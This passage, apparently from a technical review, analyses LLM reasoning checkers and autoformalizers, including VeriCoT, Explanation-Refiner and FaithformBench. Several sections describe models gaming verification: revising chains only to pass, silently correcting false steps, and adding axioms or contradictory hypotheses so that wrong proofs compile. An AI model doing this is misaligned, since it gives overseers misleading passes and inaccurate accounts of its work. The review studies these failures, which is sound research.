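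Lin reports an F1 score of 75.3 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, compared with 67.8 for ordinary retrieval. On EntailmentBank, exact matches rise from 54.3 to 61.5, and human ratings of premise plausibility on a third dataset rise from 3.1 to 4.1 out of 5. But these results are too poorly documented to support the paper's claims. The section on datasets describes different benchmarks from those in the results. Lin also announces a test of each component and a measure of contradictions but gives no figures for either, and does not state how many people rated the premises.

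Searching for outside support is still useful because it could lead to the contract that sets the payment term. But it is not enough for a retrieved statement to resemble the question. When Mo and colleagues added retrieval from a database of common knowledge to their comparison, GPT-4.1 judged 69% of the retrieved statements to be neither necessary nor sufficient for the conclusion.

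## Experiments with checkers that supply the missing premise

Methods such as OpenIKLR supply premises to answer a question, while a checker must decide whether existing reasoning holds up. The first experiments with such checkers tested explanations, which are short lists of facts meant to lead from a statement to a conclusion.

### Rewriting an explanation until a proof succeeds

The same four researchers built three systems in which a language model translates an explanation into formulas and a solver looks for a proof. If the proof fails, the model adds or rewrites facts and the process repeats. In the first system, the model also writes the initial explanation, while the other two start from explanations that people wrote.

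The first system, Logic-Explainer, explains why an everyday action is morally wrong. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, describe these steps:

1. GPT-3.5 writes facts about a statement such as "I crushed the frog" and names the moral norm that the action violates.
2. The same model translates the facts into rules. The solver already has rules for each norm, for example that physical harm to an animal violates the norm of care.
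3. The solver tries to derive a violation. If it derives the norm that the model named, the explanation counts as valid.
4. Otherwise, Logic-Explainer keeps only the facts that the solver used. It asks the model for the missing premises, and then asks it to name the norm again.

The solver also treats words as equivalent if their similarity score is above a threshold of 0.5. In the frog example, crushing is compression, compression is a pushing force, and "pushing force" is similar to "physical harm", with a score of 0.823. The same link could lead the solver to classify a gentle push as physical harm.

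| | Easy statements (166) | Hard statements (145) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid explanations, first attempt | 40.4% | 31.7% |
| Valid explanations, after three rounds | 65.1% | 55.2% |
| Score for naming the right norm, first attempt | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| Score for naming the right norm, after three rounds | 57.6 | 58.6 |
| Score of human annotators | 85.1 | 83.4 |

The scores are F1 averaged over the norms. The share of valid explanations rose by more than 23 points on both sets, but the model barely improved at naming the right norm, especially on the hard statements. An explanation counts as valid if the solver agrees with the model, even if both disagree with the human annotators. The added premises seem mostly to have supplied proofs for answers the model already had, right or wrong.

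One example is the statement "I left from the prison without checking out." The model first explained that a prison is an institution of authority and that checking out keeps people safe, but the solver found no proof. The model then added several facts, and after another round three premises remained, including that leaving a prison without permission is a form of disobedience toward the guards. But the statement does not mention permission, and a visitor who forgot to sign the register on the way out could have written it.

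Searching for missing premises was still reasonable, because reviewers judged that about 82% of a sample of the invalid explanations left out a plausible premise. They found no discernible argument in the rest. For a published collection of explanations, the researchers gave the model the correct norm in advance, and the solver confirmed 247 of 311 explanations within four rounds. Repeating the test with a deliberately wrong norm would show how much this result depended on the norm being correct.

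The second system, Explanation-Refiner, replaces the similarity matching with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every line of a proof. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) tests it on 100 items each from e-SNLI, which contains pairs of everyday sentences, and from QASC and WorldTree, which contain science questions. If a proof fails, the model is told which line failed and which facts that line used.

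One e-SNLI item starts with a woman looking through a photo album and concludes that there is a lady with a book. The explanation changed as follows:

| Attempt | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | The lady is looking through a photo album, which is a type of book. | No proof |
| Second | Two facts: women can be called ladies, and photo albums count as books. | No proof |
| Third | The same two facts, and: if a woman is perusing a photo album, then the woman is with a book. | Proof |

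The last fact is almost the bare conditional "if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true", which can always be added to fill a gap in an argument. It happens to be true, and a person probably wouldn't have bothered to write it down.

*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) presents the third system, Faithful-Refiner. It gives more of the proof search to automated provers, and it tests whether the formulas contradict one another by replacing the conclusion with "False" and trying to prove it. Once a proof succeeds, the system drops every fact the proof did not use.

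| System and model | e-SNLI, first and final | QASC, first and final | WorldTree, first and final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4 | 36%, 84% | 12%, 55% | 2%, 37% |
| Explanation-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 25%, 69% | 4%, 38% | 3%, 31% |
| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 41%, 95% | 17%, 90% | 7%, 73% |

The figures are the shares of explanations that the prover accepts at first and within ten rounds. When Faithful-Refiner's feedback to GPT-4o indicated only that a proof had failed, and not where, the share accepted within ten rounds on WorldTree fell from 56% to 17%.

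People checked the explanations that Explanation-Refiner had repaired with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found no false statements in the explanations for e-SNLI or WorldTree. For QASC, they found false statements in 2.27% of the explanations repaired with GPT-3.5 and 1.82% of those repaired with GPT-4, which corresponds to one explanation out of 44 and one out of 55. The false statements were mostly overgeneralizations, such as the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is not true of snakes.

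These error rates are low, but the test made false premises unlikely because, for both sets of science questions, the researchers used only correct answers as conclusions. A model can usually support a true conclusion with true facts. To support a wrong answer with a valid argument, it would need at least one false fact, and the same loop would keep prompting it for one.

The prover also does not detect when a general statement is too general, so it can use "All animals are mammals" to complete a proof. Faithful-Refiner therefore has a language model check words such as "all" and "some" in the formulas against real-world knowledge. Without this check, the final share of DeepSeek-V3's explanations that passed hardly changed, at 96%, 93% and 70%, so it would not have revealed the problem. But people who reviewed samples of the model's formulas found errors of this kind in 16%, 35% and 38% of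 them, and the researchers report that such errors became more common without the check.

### How VeriCoT checks a chain

These systems change an explanation until it passes. Feng and colleagues start from a chain of thought that a model has already written, and their checker, VeriCoT, looks for the premises that would justify each step. For each step it does the following:

1. *Formalization.* A language model translates the step into a formula. If this fails, the step gets the label "untranslatable".
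2. *Consistency test.* The solver checks whether the formulas accepted so far contradict the step. If they do, the label is "contradiction".
3. *Entailment test.* If the accepted formulas entail the step, it passes without any new premise.
4. *Premise generation.* Otherwise a language model proposes premises from the question, the source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates them, discards any that conflict with the accepted formulas, joins the rest with "and", and runs the entailment test again. If the step now follows, VeriCoT accepts both the premises and the step. If it does not, the label is "ungrounded".
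5. *Optional judge.* An LLM judge, a language model that rates an output, assesses each premise. For a premise from a document, it decides whether the document supports it. For a common-sense premise, it decides whether the premise is acceptable given the context and the step.

A chain is valid only if every step passes. For the chain about Charlie, born in 2005, whose eligibility for benefits in 2023 is in question, the procedure goes like this:

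| Step | Added premise | Where the premise comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | The question |
| Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth | Common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | The document |
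| Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023 | None | – |

The first premise repeats the step it supports, which is harmless here because the statement is in the question. The document's rule is broader than the third step needs, but it entails the step because everyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21. The fourth step then follows from the others.

Feng and colleagues say VeriCoT would label the third step "ungrounded" if the document did not contain the rule. That depends on the language model that proposes premises, which could propose the same rule as common sense. The solver would then accept it, and only the judge, which is optional, could reject it.

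### Three chains that failed and then passed

The paper's appendix prints one chain for each error label. In each case, the model that wrote the chain was given the reason the chain failed and wrote a revision that passed, but not every revision fixed the problem.

The "ungrounded" chain comes from ProofWriter, the set of artificial rules and facts about animals and people. In one step, the model wrote that the mouse eats the tiger and that "no other eating relationships exist". This is false, because in the text the rabbit also eats the dog. VeriCoT could not report a contradiction because it collects premises only as the steps need them, and it had not collected that fact. A step labelled "ungrounded" can therefore contradict the document. The model removed the false claim, which its argument did not need, and the rest of the chain passed.

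The "contradiction" chain is about whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. According to the document, these pores let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass. The chain ends with the conclusion that large therapeutic molecules can pass through them. VeriCoT had added, as common sense, that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, so it reported a contradiction.

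The revised chain argues from one kind of channel, Cx43, which according to the document admits both small molecules and macromolecules. It passed, although the printed premises include these four:

- Cx43 channels are connexin hemichannels.
- Connexin hemichannels admit only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons.
- Cx43 channels admit macromolecules.
- Macromolecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons.

All four can be true together only if there are no Cx43 channels or no macromolecules. The solver reports no contradiction because none of the formulas states that a macromolecule exists, so it can satisfy them all by assuming there are none. The first version failed because it asserted that a large molecule passes through a hemichannel. The revision removed that assertion but kept the conflicting claims.

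The "untranslatable" chain concerns US tax law. The question is whether section 3306(c)(1) applies to Alice, an American employer who paid Bob for farm work. The reference text states that the section "applies to agricultural labor". The third step of the chain claims that it covers *all* agricultural labor, and VeriCoT supplied the premise that anyone who performs agricultural labor is covered. As a formula, this premise is identical to part of the step. VeriCoT wrongly labeled it common sense, since readers would have to look up the scope of a statute.

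VeriCoT did not flag that step. The chain failed at the fourth step, a warning that there might be "jurisdictional implications" and that the text gave no geographical limits. The formulas cannot express that something might be the case. The model deleted the warning, and the revised chain passed.

### Right and wrong answers among the chains that pass

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on chains written for three kinds of questions: 400 from ProofWriter, 340 from BioASQ, which asks biomedical questions about research abstracts, and 367 from LegalBench-SARA, which is about US tax law. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, did the language model's work in the checker. The results were:

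| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Passing chains with the right answer (precision) | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| All chains with the right answer (accuracy) | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Chains that pass and have the right answer | 42.5% | 21.3% | 13.2% |

Precision is higher than accuracy on all three sets, so a chain that passes is more likely to have the right answer than a chain picked at random. But most answers were right to begin with, which makes it hard to tell from precision alone how well the checker separates right answers from wrong ones. It is more informative to compare how often each kind passes. For ProofWriter, the calculation is:

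1. 75.8% of all chains have the right answer, and 42.5% of all chains have the right answer and pass. So 42.5 / 75.8 = 56.1% of the chains with right answers pass.
2. 100 − 75.8 = 24.2% of all chains have a wrong answer, and 45.2 − 42.5 = 2.7% have a wrong answer and pass. So 2.7 / 24.2 = 11.2% of the chains with wrong answers pass.
3. 56.1 / 11.2 = 5.0, so right answers pass about five times as often as wrong ones.

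The same arithmetic for the other sets gives:

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass | 42.5 / 75.8 = 56.1% | 21.3 / 81.4 = 26.2% | 13.2 / 80.0 = 16.5% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 2.7 / 24.2 = 11.2% | 4.0 / 18.6 = 21.5% | 2.0 / 20.0 = 10.0% |
| Ratio | 5.0 | 1.2 | 1.65 |

The ratio shows how much a pass should change a reader's confidence in an answer. Before the check, the odds that a BioASQ answer is right are 81.4 to 18.6, or about 4.4 to 1. A pass multiplies these odds by 1.2, which gives about 5.3 to 1. A ratio of 1 would mean that a pass gives no information about whether the answer is right.

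The ratios for BioASQ and SARA are also uncertain because they rest on few chains. About 14 wrong answers passed on BioASQ and about 7 on SARA. The differences between right and wrong answers on these two datasets could be due to chance, but the difference on ProofWriter is far too large for that.

Failing the check is an even weaker sign of a wrong answer on the two harder sets. On BioASQ, 19.5% of the chains that fail have a wrong answer, compared with 18.6% of all chains. On SARA, the figures are 21.2% and 20.0%, and discarding every chain that fails would throw out more than four fifths of the right answers.

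ProofWriter is also the dataset where a missing premise matters least. Feng and colleagues left out all questions with the answer "Unknown", so every remaining question can be answered from the facts and rules in the text. VeriCoT mainly has to find the right rules and copy them. The evidence that passing the check indicates sound reasoning is weak in law and medicine, where writers leave out more and a wrong premise does more harm.

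All these figures measure whether the answers are correct, but a checker is supposed to assess steps, so a chain that reaches the right answer using a false premise counts as a success in these tables.

Chains that pass the check but reach wrong answers make up 2.7%, 4.0% and 2.0% of all chains. True premises entail only true conclusions, so if the answer key is right and the last step states the answer, each of these chains must contain a false premise or a bad translation. Chains with right answers may have the same flaws, so these figures probably underestimate how common the flaws are. Measuring the gap would require reviewing individual steps.

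### What the supplied premises contribute

Feng and colleagues also ran a version of VeriCoT that did not generate premises. A step that reported something from the document or from common sense only had to be consistent with the accepted formulas, while an inference had to follow from them. The share of chains that passed was 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% (about two chains) on SARA. Of the chains that passed, 100%, 57.1% and 50.0%, respectively, had the right answer.

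So nearly all of VeriCoT's passes depend on premises that it adds. These premises do not always repair a doubtful step, because many are sentences from the source, such as the rule about children under 21, that the checker has to translate before the solver can use them. The published pass rates do not separate these from premises that the model supplied from its own knowledge.

Two other checkers passed fewer chains than the full VeriCoT. An adapted version of Explanation-Refiner passed 14.8%, 1.5% and 6.8%, and a method that translates all steps directly into formulas passed 10.0%, 5.9% and 4.8%. On SARA, both had higher precision than VeriCoT, at 92.0% and 94.1%, though each passed only about two dozen chains or fewer.

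Feng and colleagues emphasize the share of chains that pass and have the right answer, and VeriCoT leads on this measure for all three sets. But passing chains with wrong answers does not lower a checker's score. A program that passed every chain would score 75.8%, 81.4% and 80.0%, compared with VeriCoT's 42.5%, 21.3% and 13.2%.

The judge rated the premises as follows:

| Rating | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
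|---|---|---|---|
| Source supports the premise | 96.4% | 87.3% | 93.5% |
| Common-sense premise is acceptable | 90.5% | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| Common-sense premise is necessary for the step | 77.4% | 81.1% | 77.0% |

Feng and colleagues take these ratings as confirmation that the premises are of high quality, but a chain of reasoning needs all of its premises to be acceptable. If a chain about tax law relies on two common-sense premises, and errors in them are independent, both are acceptable in only about 70% of cases (0.839 × 0.839). The ratings also come from a language model, which may rely on the same assumptions as the model that proposed the premises. If both models treat invoices as payable within 30 days, the judge will rate that premise acceptable.

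Between 19% and 23% of the common-sense premises were unnecessary. VeriCoT keeps every candidate that does not conflict with the accepted formulas, and does not look for the smallest sufficient set. An unnecessary premise stays among the accepted formulas and might cause VeriCoT to reject a true statement or accept a false one in a later step.

Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT "cannot guarantee that the NL CoT or the premises are correct", where the NL CoT is the chain of thought in natural language. One reason is that the translation may not match the text. The translating model may even correct a mistake in the text without anyone noticing.

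VeriCoT does provide a list of premises, each with its source. For the invoice, the list might contain "The payment term is 30 days (common sense)". A reader who sees this knows to look up the payment term, which they wouldn't know from seeing only that the chain passed.

### Revising and training models to pass

The check can also serve as feedback. When a chain failed, Feng and colleagues showed the model the errors, the formulas and the added premises, and asked it to revise its reasoning. They then ran VeriCoT on the new version. Pass rates rose on all three sets, but accuracy hardly moved:

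| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass, before and after | 45.2%, 60.1% | 25.3%, 33.4% | 15.2%, 25.2% |
| Accuracy, before and after | 75.8%, 74.1% | 81.4%, 82.0% | 80.0%, 81.4% |
| Wrong answers that pass, before and after | 11.2%, 23.2% | 21.5%, 25.6% | 10.0%, 19.4% |
| Ratio of right to wrong, before and after | 5.0, 3.2 | 1.2, 1.4 | 1.65, 1.4 |

The last two rows use the same arithmetic as before. After revision, wrong answers on ProofWriter and SARA were about twice as likely to pass, so a pass at that stage is weaker evidence there than a pass on the first attempt. On BioASQ, wrong answers became slightly less likely to pass, but the change was too small to mean much. The revised chains about hemichannels and tax law show how a wrong answer can pass after revision. A model that is told why its chain failed can remove whatever caused the failure and keep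 the rest.

Also showing the model the judge's ratings made little difference. Precision after revision was 90.4% with the ratings and 90.1% without them on ProofWriter, 83.8% and 86.3% on BioASQ, and 85.5% either way on SARA.

Feng and colleagues then used the check to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Training on chains that had passed both the solver and the judge gave higher accuracy than training on randomly chosen chains (51.1% against 47.3% on ProofWriter and 79.7% against 78.5% on BioASQ). Next, they trained the model to prefer chains that passed over chains for the same question that failed. This raised the pass rate from 23.2% to 27.8% on ProofWriter and from 22.9% to 26.8% on BioASQ, while accuracy went from 51.1% to 51.8% on ProofWriter and from 79.7% to 79.4% on BioASQ. The first training step probably helped because the selected chains reached the right answer more often,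 while the second mostly taught the model to write chains that pass.

### Checkers that leave the gap open

A checker can look for a step's premises among the existing statements and report when those statements are not enough, instead of supplying what is missing.

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to mathematics in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. A language model links each step to the earlier steps it depends on and checks it against only those. This helps in long solutions, where the relevant statement may be many lines back. Models found at least 90% of the premises, and checking steps this way made error detection 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate. The method also distinguishes a step that is wrong in itself from one that follows correctly from an earlier mistake.

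For the invoice step, such a checker would link "overdue on 10 April" to the invoice date and find no statement about the payment term. No solver is involved, so whether the checker reports a gap depends on the language model that checks the step.

Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, use a theorem prover and report which parts of an argument it could confirm. Their pipeline answers questions with "true", "false" or "uncertain" in three stages:

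1. A language model writes an argument as a list of claims, each with the premises or earlier claims that support it, and gives an answer.
2. The prover tests each claim separately against its stated support. The pipeline keeps the claims that it can prove and omits the others. It does not rewrite an unproved claim or count it against the model.
3. If the model answered "true" or "false", that answer stands. If it answered "uncertain", the prover tries to derive the statement or its negation from the original premises and the proved claims, and the pipeline changes the answer if it succeeds.

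The output includes a validation status, which records whether the prover confirmed all, some or none of the claims. Canoğlu and Qara report that this status predicts how reliable an answer is. If a model concluded that the invoice was overdue without knowing the payment term, the answer would remain "true", but the status would reflect that the claim was unproved.

The third stage, which Canoğlu and Qara call "repair", adds no premise from outside the problem. Everything that follows from the proved claims already follows from the original premises, so if the translations are right, the third stage cannot make an unsupported answer provable. The stage helps because the claims break a long proof into pieces that are easier to translate and prove.

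The experiments used five language models and four sets of logic problems. On FOLIO and ProverQA, the two hardest sets, the method's average accuracy was 88.4% and 78.8%, compared with 83.1% and 73.9% for the best competing method. On ProverQA, the models' own answers before the third stage were right only 65.0% of the time, largely because the models answered "uncertain" too often. Across all the tests, the third stage corrected 326 answers and changed 19 from right to wrong.

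The 19 errors show that leaving gaps open does not remove the risk of translation errors. In each case, the right answer was "uncertain", but the prover found a proof. Unless the answer key is wrong, the translation must have added something that the premises do not support. Still, about 17 answers improved for each one that got worse. This compares well with OpenIKLR's record on false conclusions, but Mo and colleagues had deleted premises that their problems needed, and a method that adds no premises could not have solved those problems.

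The pipeline also keeps a wrong answer of "true" from the model even when the prover could not confirm any of the claims, so the user has to check the validation status.

Other checkers use a language model as a grader and ask it to sort the problems it finds. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, describe a pipeline that solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. One prompt asks the model to write a proof and another asks it to check the proof line by line. The checking prompt defines two kinds of problem:

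- A *critical error* breaks the chain of reasoning, for example through a false calculation or an invalid inference. The grader does not check any further steps that depend on it.
- A *justification gap* is a step whose conclusion may be correct but whose argument is incomplete. The grader explains what is missing, assumes the conclusion for the sake of argument, and goes on to check the rest.

The grader is prompted not to correct errors or fill gaps. Its report goes back to the model that wrote the proof, and that model has to supply the missing argument.

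Logically, assuming a step's conclusion is the same as adding it as a premise, which would make any step pass. Here the grader reports the assumption as a gap, so the step does not count as proved, and the grader can still find errors in later steps. For the unpaid invoice, a grader using these labels should report a justification gap if nobody has stated the payment term, and a critical error if it has a contract that gives 60 days.

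The labels depend on the grader's judgment, and a model that fills in the 30 days while reading may not notice that the argument has a gap. The label also does not show whether the gap can be closed. In mathematics, the writer can often close it by arguing further from the statements already given. The payment term, however, does not follow from anything in the chain, so someone has to find the contract.

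## Tests of whether repair hides errors

To find out how often a system passes wrong steps, an experimenter needs steps that are known to be wrong. VeriCoT's precision figures do not answer this question because they concern answers, not steps. Several experiments from 2026 use planted errors instead, and most follow the same procedure:

1. Take steps that people have confirmed as correct.
2. Change each one so that it is wrong, for example by altering a number.
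3. Give the system both versions.
4. Count the wrong steps that pass and the correct steps that fail.

Tests need to count the correct steps that pass as well as the wrong ones, because a system that rejected everything would never pass a wrong step. Together, the counts show whether correct steps pass more often than wrong ones, which is important to check because some premise will repair almost any step.

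Suppose the correct step is "The invoice is dated 3 March and payable within 30 days, so it was overdue on 10 April", and the experimenter changes 10 April to 20 March. Payment was due on 2 April, so the new conclusion contradicts the stated premises, and no premise consistent with them can repair the step. If the step passes, the system must have changed something in translation or accepted premises that contradict one another. But if the step had left out the 30-day term, the system could pass it by supplying a 14-day term.

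These experiments test parts of checkers like VeriCoT, mainly formalizers (models that translate text into formulas) and LLM judges, but none tests a complete checker.

### Correct steps and their false twins

For *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning from ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 chains that language models wrote and experts labeled as correct or not. Cornish and colleagues kept the 1,179 chains without errors and had GPT-5.2 split them into steps and link each step to the earlier ones it depends on. They left out 2,298 steps that only introduce notation, such as "Let x = 5".

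GPT-5.2 then rewrote each remaining step to include a plausible mistake, such as a wrong sign or a slightly changed bound. Three language models judged 97.8% of the rewritten steps to be false. Four people checked a sample of 219 and agreed with GPT-5.2's verdict on 95.9%.

Eight formalizers translated every step and its false twin into statements for Lean, a proof assistant similar to Isabelle/HOL. Four were small models trained for this task (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun, with 7 or 8 billion parameters). The other four were the large general models Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus.

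The formalizers wrote only the statements. Another model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, tried to prove each statement and also to prove its negation. Lean checks every proof, so a success in either direction is reliable, but the prover may also fail in both. The results give three rates:

- The *false-negative rate* is the share of correct steps whose translation the prover refuted. In these cases the formalizer has turned a true claim into a false one.
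- The *false-positive rate* is the share of false twins whose translation the prover proved. Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction.
- The *failure rate* is the share of all inputs, correct and false, for which the formalizer produced no usable Lean statement.

A lower bound on unfaithful translation is half the false-negative rate plus half the false-positive rate plus the failure rate. Suppose a formalizer receives 1,000 correct steps and their 1,000 twins. The prover refutes 50 of the correct steps (5%) and proves 200 of the twins (20%), and the formalizer fails on 300 of the 2,000 inputs (15%). The bound is 2.5 + 10 + 15 = 27.5%, or 550 bad outcomes out of 2,000.

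All four specialized formalizers silently corrected many errors. Goedel did so most often, especially on the three hardest of the four datasets, but it also had the lowest false-negative rate and the fewest failures. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, all four had high false-positive rates. The general models silently corrected errors less often than the specialized ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower combined bound than Goedel on every dataset.

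Cornish and colleagues conclude that training specialized formalizers creates a tension, because the ones that handle correct steps best are also the most likely to correct wrong ones. Part of this pattern may come from how the paper calculates the rates. A twin can count as silently corrected only if the formalizer produces a usable statement and the prover can prove it. Among the specialized formalizers, only Goedel failed on less than 10% of its inputs on the three harder datasets, so the others had fewer chances to silently correct a twin. But the general models also failed rarely, and they silently corrected less, so producing usable statements and preserving errors can go together.

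The prompt may explain some of the general models' advantage. It forbade them to correct mathematical errors and included an example that translates "5000 + 4000 + 8000 = 14365" exactly as written.

Cornish and colleagues also repeated the test on the specialized formalizers with errors planted by fixed rules, such as changing the last number in a step. This changed the share of false twins that the prover proved by the following number of percentage points:

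| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel | +2.0 | +10.8 | +10.8 | +8.8 |
| StepFun | +2.0 | +5.0 | +3.3 | +3.6 |
| Kimina | +1.7 | +0.8 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Herald | −1.8 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.1 |

They suggest that a strong model finds these mechanical errors easier to spot and correct. Some of the increase may be harmless, because the rules occasionally produce a statement that is still true, such as when "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd". The ranking of the four formalizers stayed the same.

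A low rate on this test does not show that a formalizer is faithful. The test counts no error if the prover is too weak to settle a statement. A formalizer could also score perfectly by judging the steps instead of translating them, writing "0 = 0" for every correct step and "0 = 1" for every false one.

### How a false step becomes provable

In one example from Cornish and colleagues, x is a real number with 3ˣ = 5. It follows that 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45, but in the false twin, 3ˣ⁺² = 51. Kimina translated the twin with one change, declaring x to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, because 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, so the hypothesis is impossible and any statement follows from it, including the false claim. When Kimina translated the correct version, it declared x to be a real number.

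The translation contains both formulas from the text, and a reader could easily miss the one symbol that changed. A consistency test would catch the change, because a solver can prove that no natural number satisfies the hypothesis.

Other examples show further ways in which a false step passed:

| False step | What the formalizer did | Why the proof succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | StepFun wrote 108 | The corrected claim is true |
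| The length of the line segment is 12 (it is 13) | GPT-5.2 wrote "12 = 12" | Nothing about the segment is left |
| Change = amount paid + total cost | Claude Opus 4.7 added the same equation as a hypothesis | The conclusion is among the premises |
| 1000 − 2 = 686 | Kimina added rates and totals that cannot all be true | The premises contradict one another |
| 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | Qwen Plus declared n a natural number | Lean rounds natural-number division down, so both sides are 0 |

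Only the third and fourth rows show false repairs made by adding a premise. The usual restrictions from logic would exclude both premises, since one restates the conclusion and the other fails the consistency test. Those restrictions would not help with the remaining rows, where the formalizer changed the claim itself.

A formalizer can also make the opposite error and drop a premise that the step needs. In one example, a, b and c are the three solutions of x³ + 3x − 1 = 0, which makes a³ + b³ + c³ equal to 3. Herald kept only the fact that abc = 1. The prover then refuted the statement with the values 1, −1 and −1, whose product is 1 but whose cubes add up to −1. A checker that used this translation would reject a correct step because of a gap the formalizer had introduced.

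### Proofs with a deleted justification

Translating a whole proof gives a model more opportunities to repair it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026) tests seven models on translating problems and proofs from two mathematics datasets, miniF2F and MATH-500, after making 2,637 small edits to them. Some edits change a number or symbol. In one example, a proof derives 2x = 14 from 2x + 3 = 17, and the edit changes 14 to 16. Other edits leave a gap by deleting the justification of a step but keeping its result.

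A faithful translation would keep the wrong number or leave the unsupported claim unproved. The table shows how often five of the models restored the original number or filled the gap, as a share of the outputs that a judge could classify:

| Model | Changed number in the proof (miniF2F, MATH-500) | Deleted justification (miniF2F, MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.9%, 93.7% | 78.6%, 63.5% |
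| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 94.7%, 97.1% | 81.5%, 62.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 89.9%, 93.4% | 62.9%, 60.5% |
| ProofBridge | 60.6%, 58.6% | 86.4%, 72.3% |
| ProofFlow | 67.4%, 75.6% | 71.4%, 67.1% |

ProofBridge and ProofFlow, which were developed for translating proofs, preserved wrong numbers more often than the other systems but were no better at leaving gaps open. The smallest Kimina prover scored highest for leaving gaps open, mostly because it left whole proofs empty.

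A model that fills a gap in these proofs has not made a false repair, because Gui and colleagues deleted correct reasoning, and supplying it shows that the claim follows. This does no harm to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it misleads a teacher or checker who needs to know whether the written proof is complete.

The models also followed edits to the theorem more often than edits to the proof. ProofBridge kept a changed number in 78.6% of classified miniF2F cases when the change was in the theorem, but in 39.4% when it was in the proof. Gui and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward proofs that look consistent with the theorem and the surrounding text, so one wrong line in an otherwise sound argument tends to disappear.

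*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean, and it provides evidence from errors that were not planted. Experts judged that the system had translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully (about 2%), compared with 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). The most common cause, in 12 cases, was a small slip such as a missing transpose, which left matrices with incompatible dimensions. Lean would not compile the flawed statement, so the loop that revised the code using compiler feedback corrected the slip, despite an instruction in the prompt to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. With only 117 incorrect steps, the 19% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, but it is clearly higher than the rate for correct steps.

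### Axioms added to finish a proof

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) uses problems about everyday subjects, which leave more room for added premises than mathematical problems do. Mathematical problems can draw on Lean's library of definitions, but here the model has to write the axioms itself, and Lean accepts whatever axioms it receives. Each problem gives premises in English and a conclusion, and the task is to decide whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain given the premises. Of the 303 problems, 203 come from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, where every answer is yes or no.

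Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, running each condition three times. They call an error "formalization gaming" if it makes a proof compile that would not have compiled with a faithful translation, whether or not the model meant to cheat.

In the one-pass condition, the model writes the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. There were three versions:

- *Baseline:* the model chooses the answer.
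- *Directed:* the prompt specifies the answer to prove, "true" in one run and "false" in another. The model may report failure.
- *Nudged:* the same, but with a hint that a literal translation may not be enough, and without an example of a reported failure.

The models rarely forced a proof. In the baseline version, 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right. When the prompt specified an answer, they reported failure 40% to 76% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, examined 124 wrong definite answers and found the translation faithful in 95 of them. The hint seems to have had some effect, since 17 of the 49 errors in the nudged version involved an unfaithful translation, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two versions. The most common unfaithful addition was a common-sense claim missing from the premises.

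A faithful translation should not allow a model to prove both "true" and "false" for the same problem. On FOLIO, this happened for 7 to 11 problems, depending on the model and version. Most of these had faulty premises, such as one in which James both works and does not work in the lab. After Kim and colleagues removed the problems with faulty premises, at most four contradictory cases remained.

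In the two-stage condition, the model first writes the axioms and the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. It then receives this code and the original text, and has to supply the proof without changing the axioms or the theorem. This is closer to how a checker works when it formalizes a step before trying to justify it.

The results were much worse. FOLIO has 69 problems whose right answer is "uncertain", which makes 207 attempts over three runs. They resemble steps with the verdict "neither", and a model that answers "true" or "false" has decided something that the premises leave open:

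| | Definite answers, one pass (baseline) | Definite answers, two stages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13 of 207 | 90 of 207 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 of 207 | 55 of 207 |

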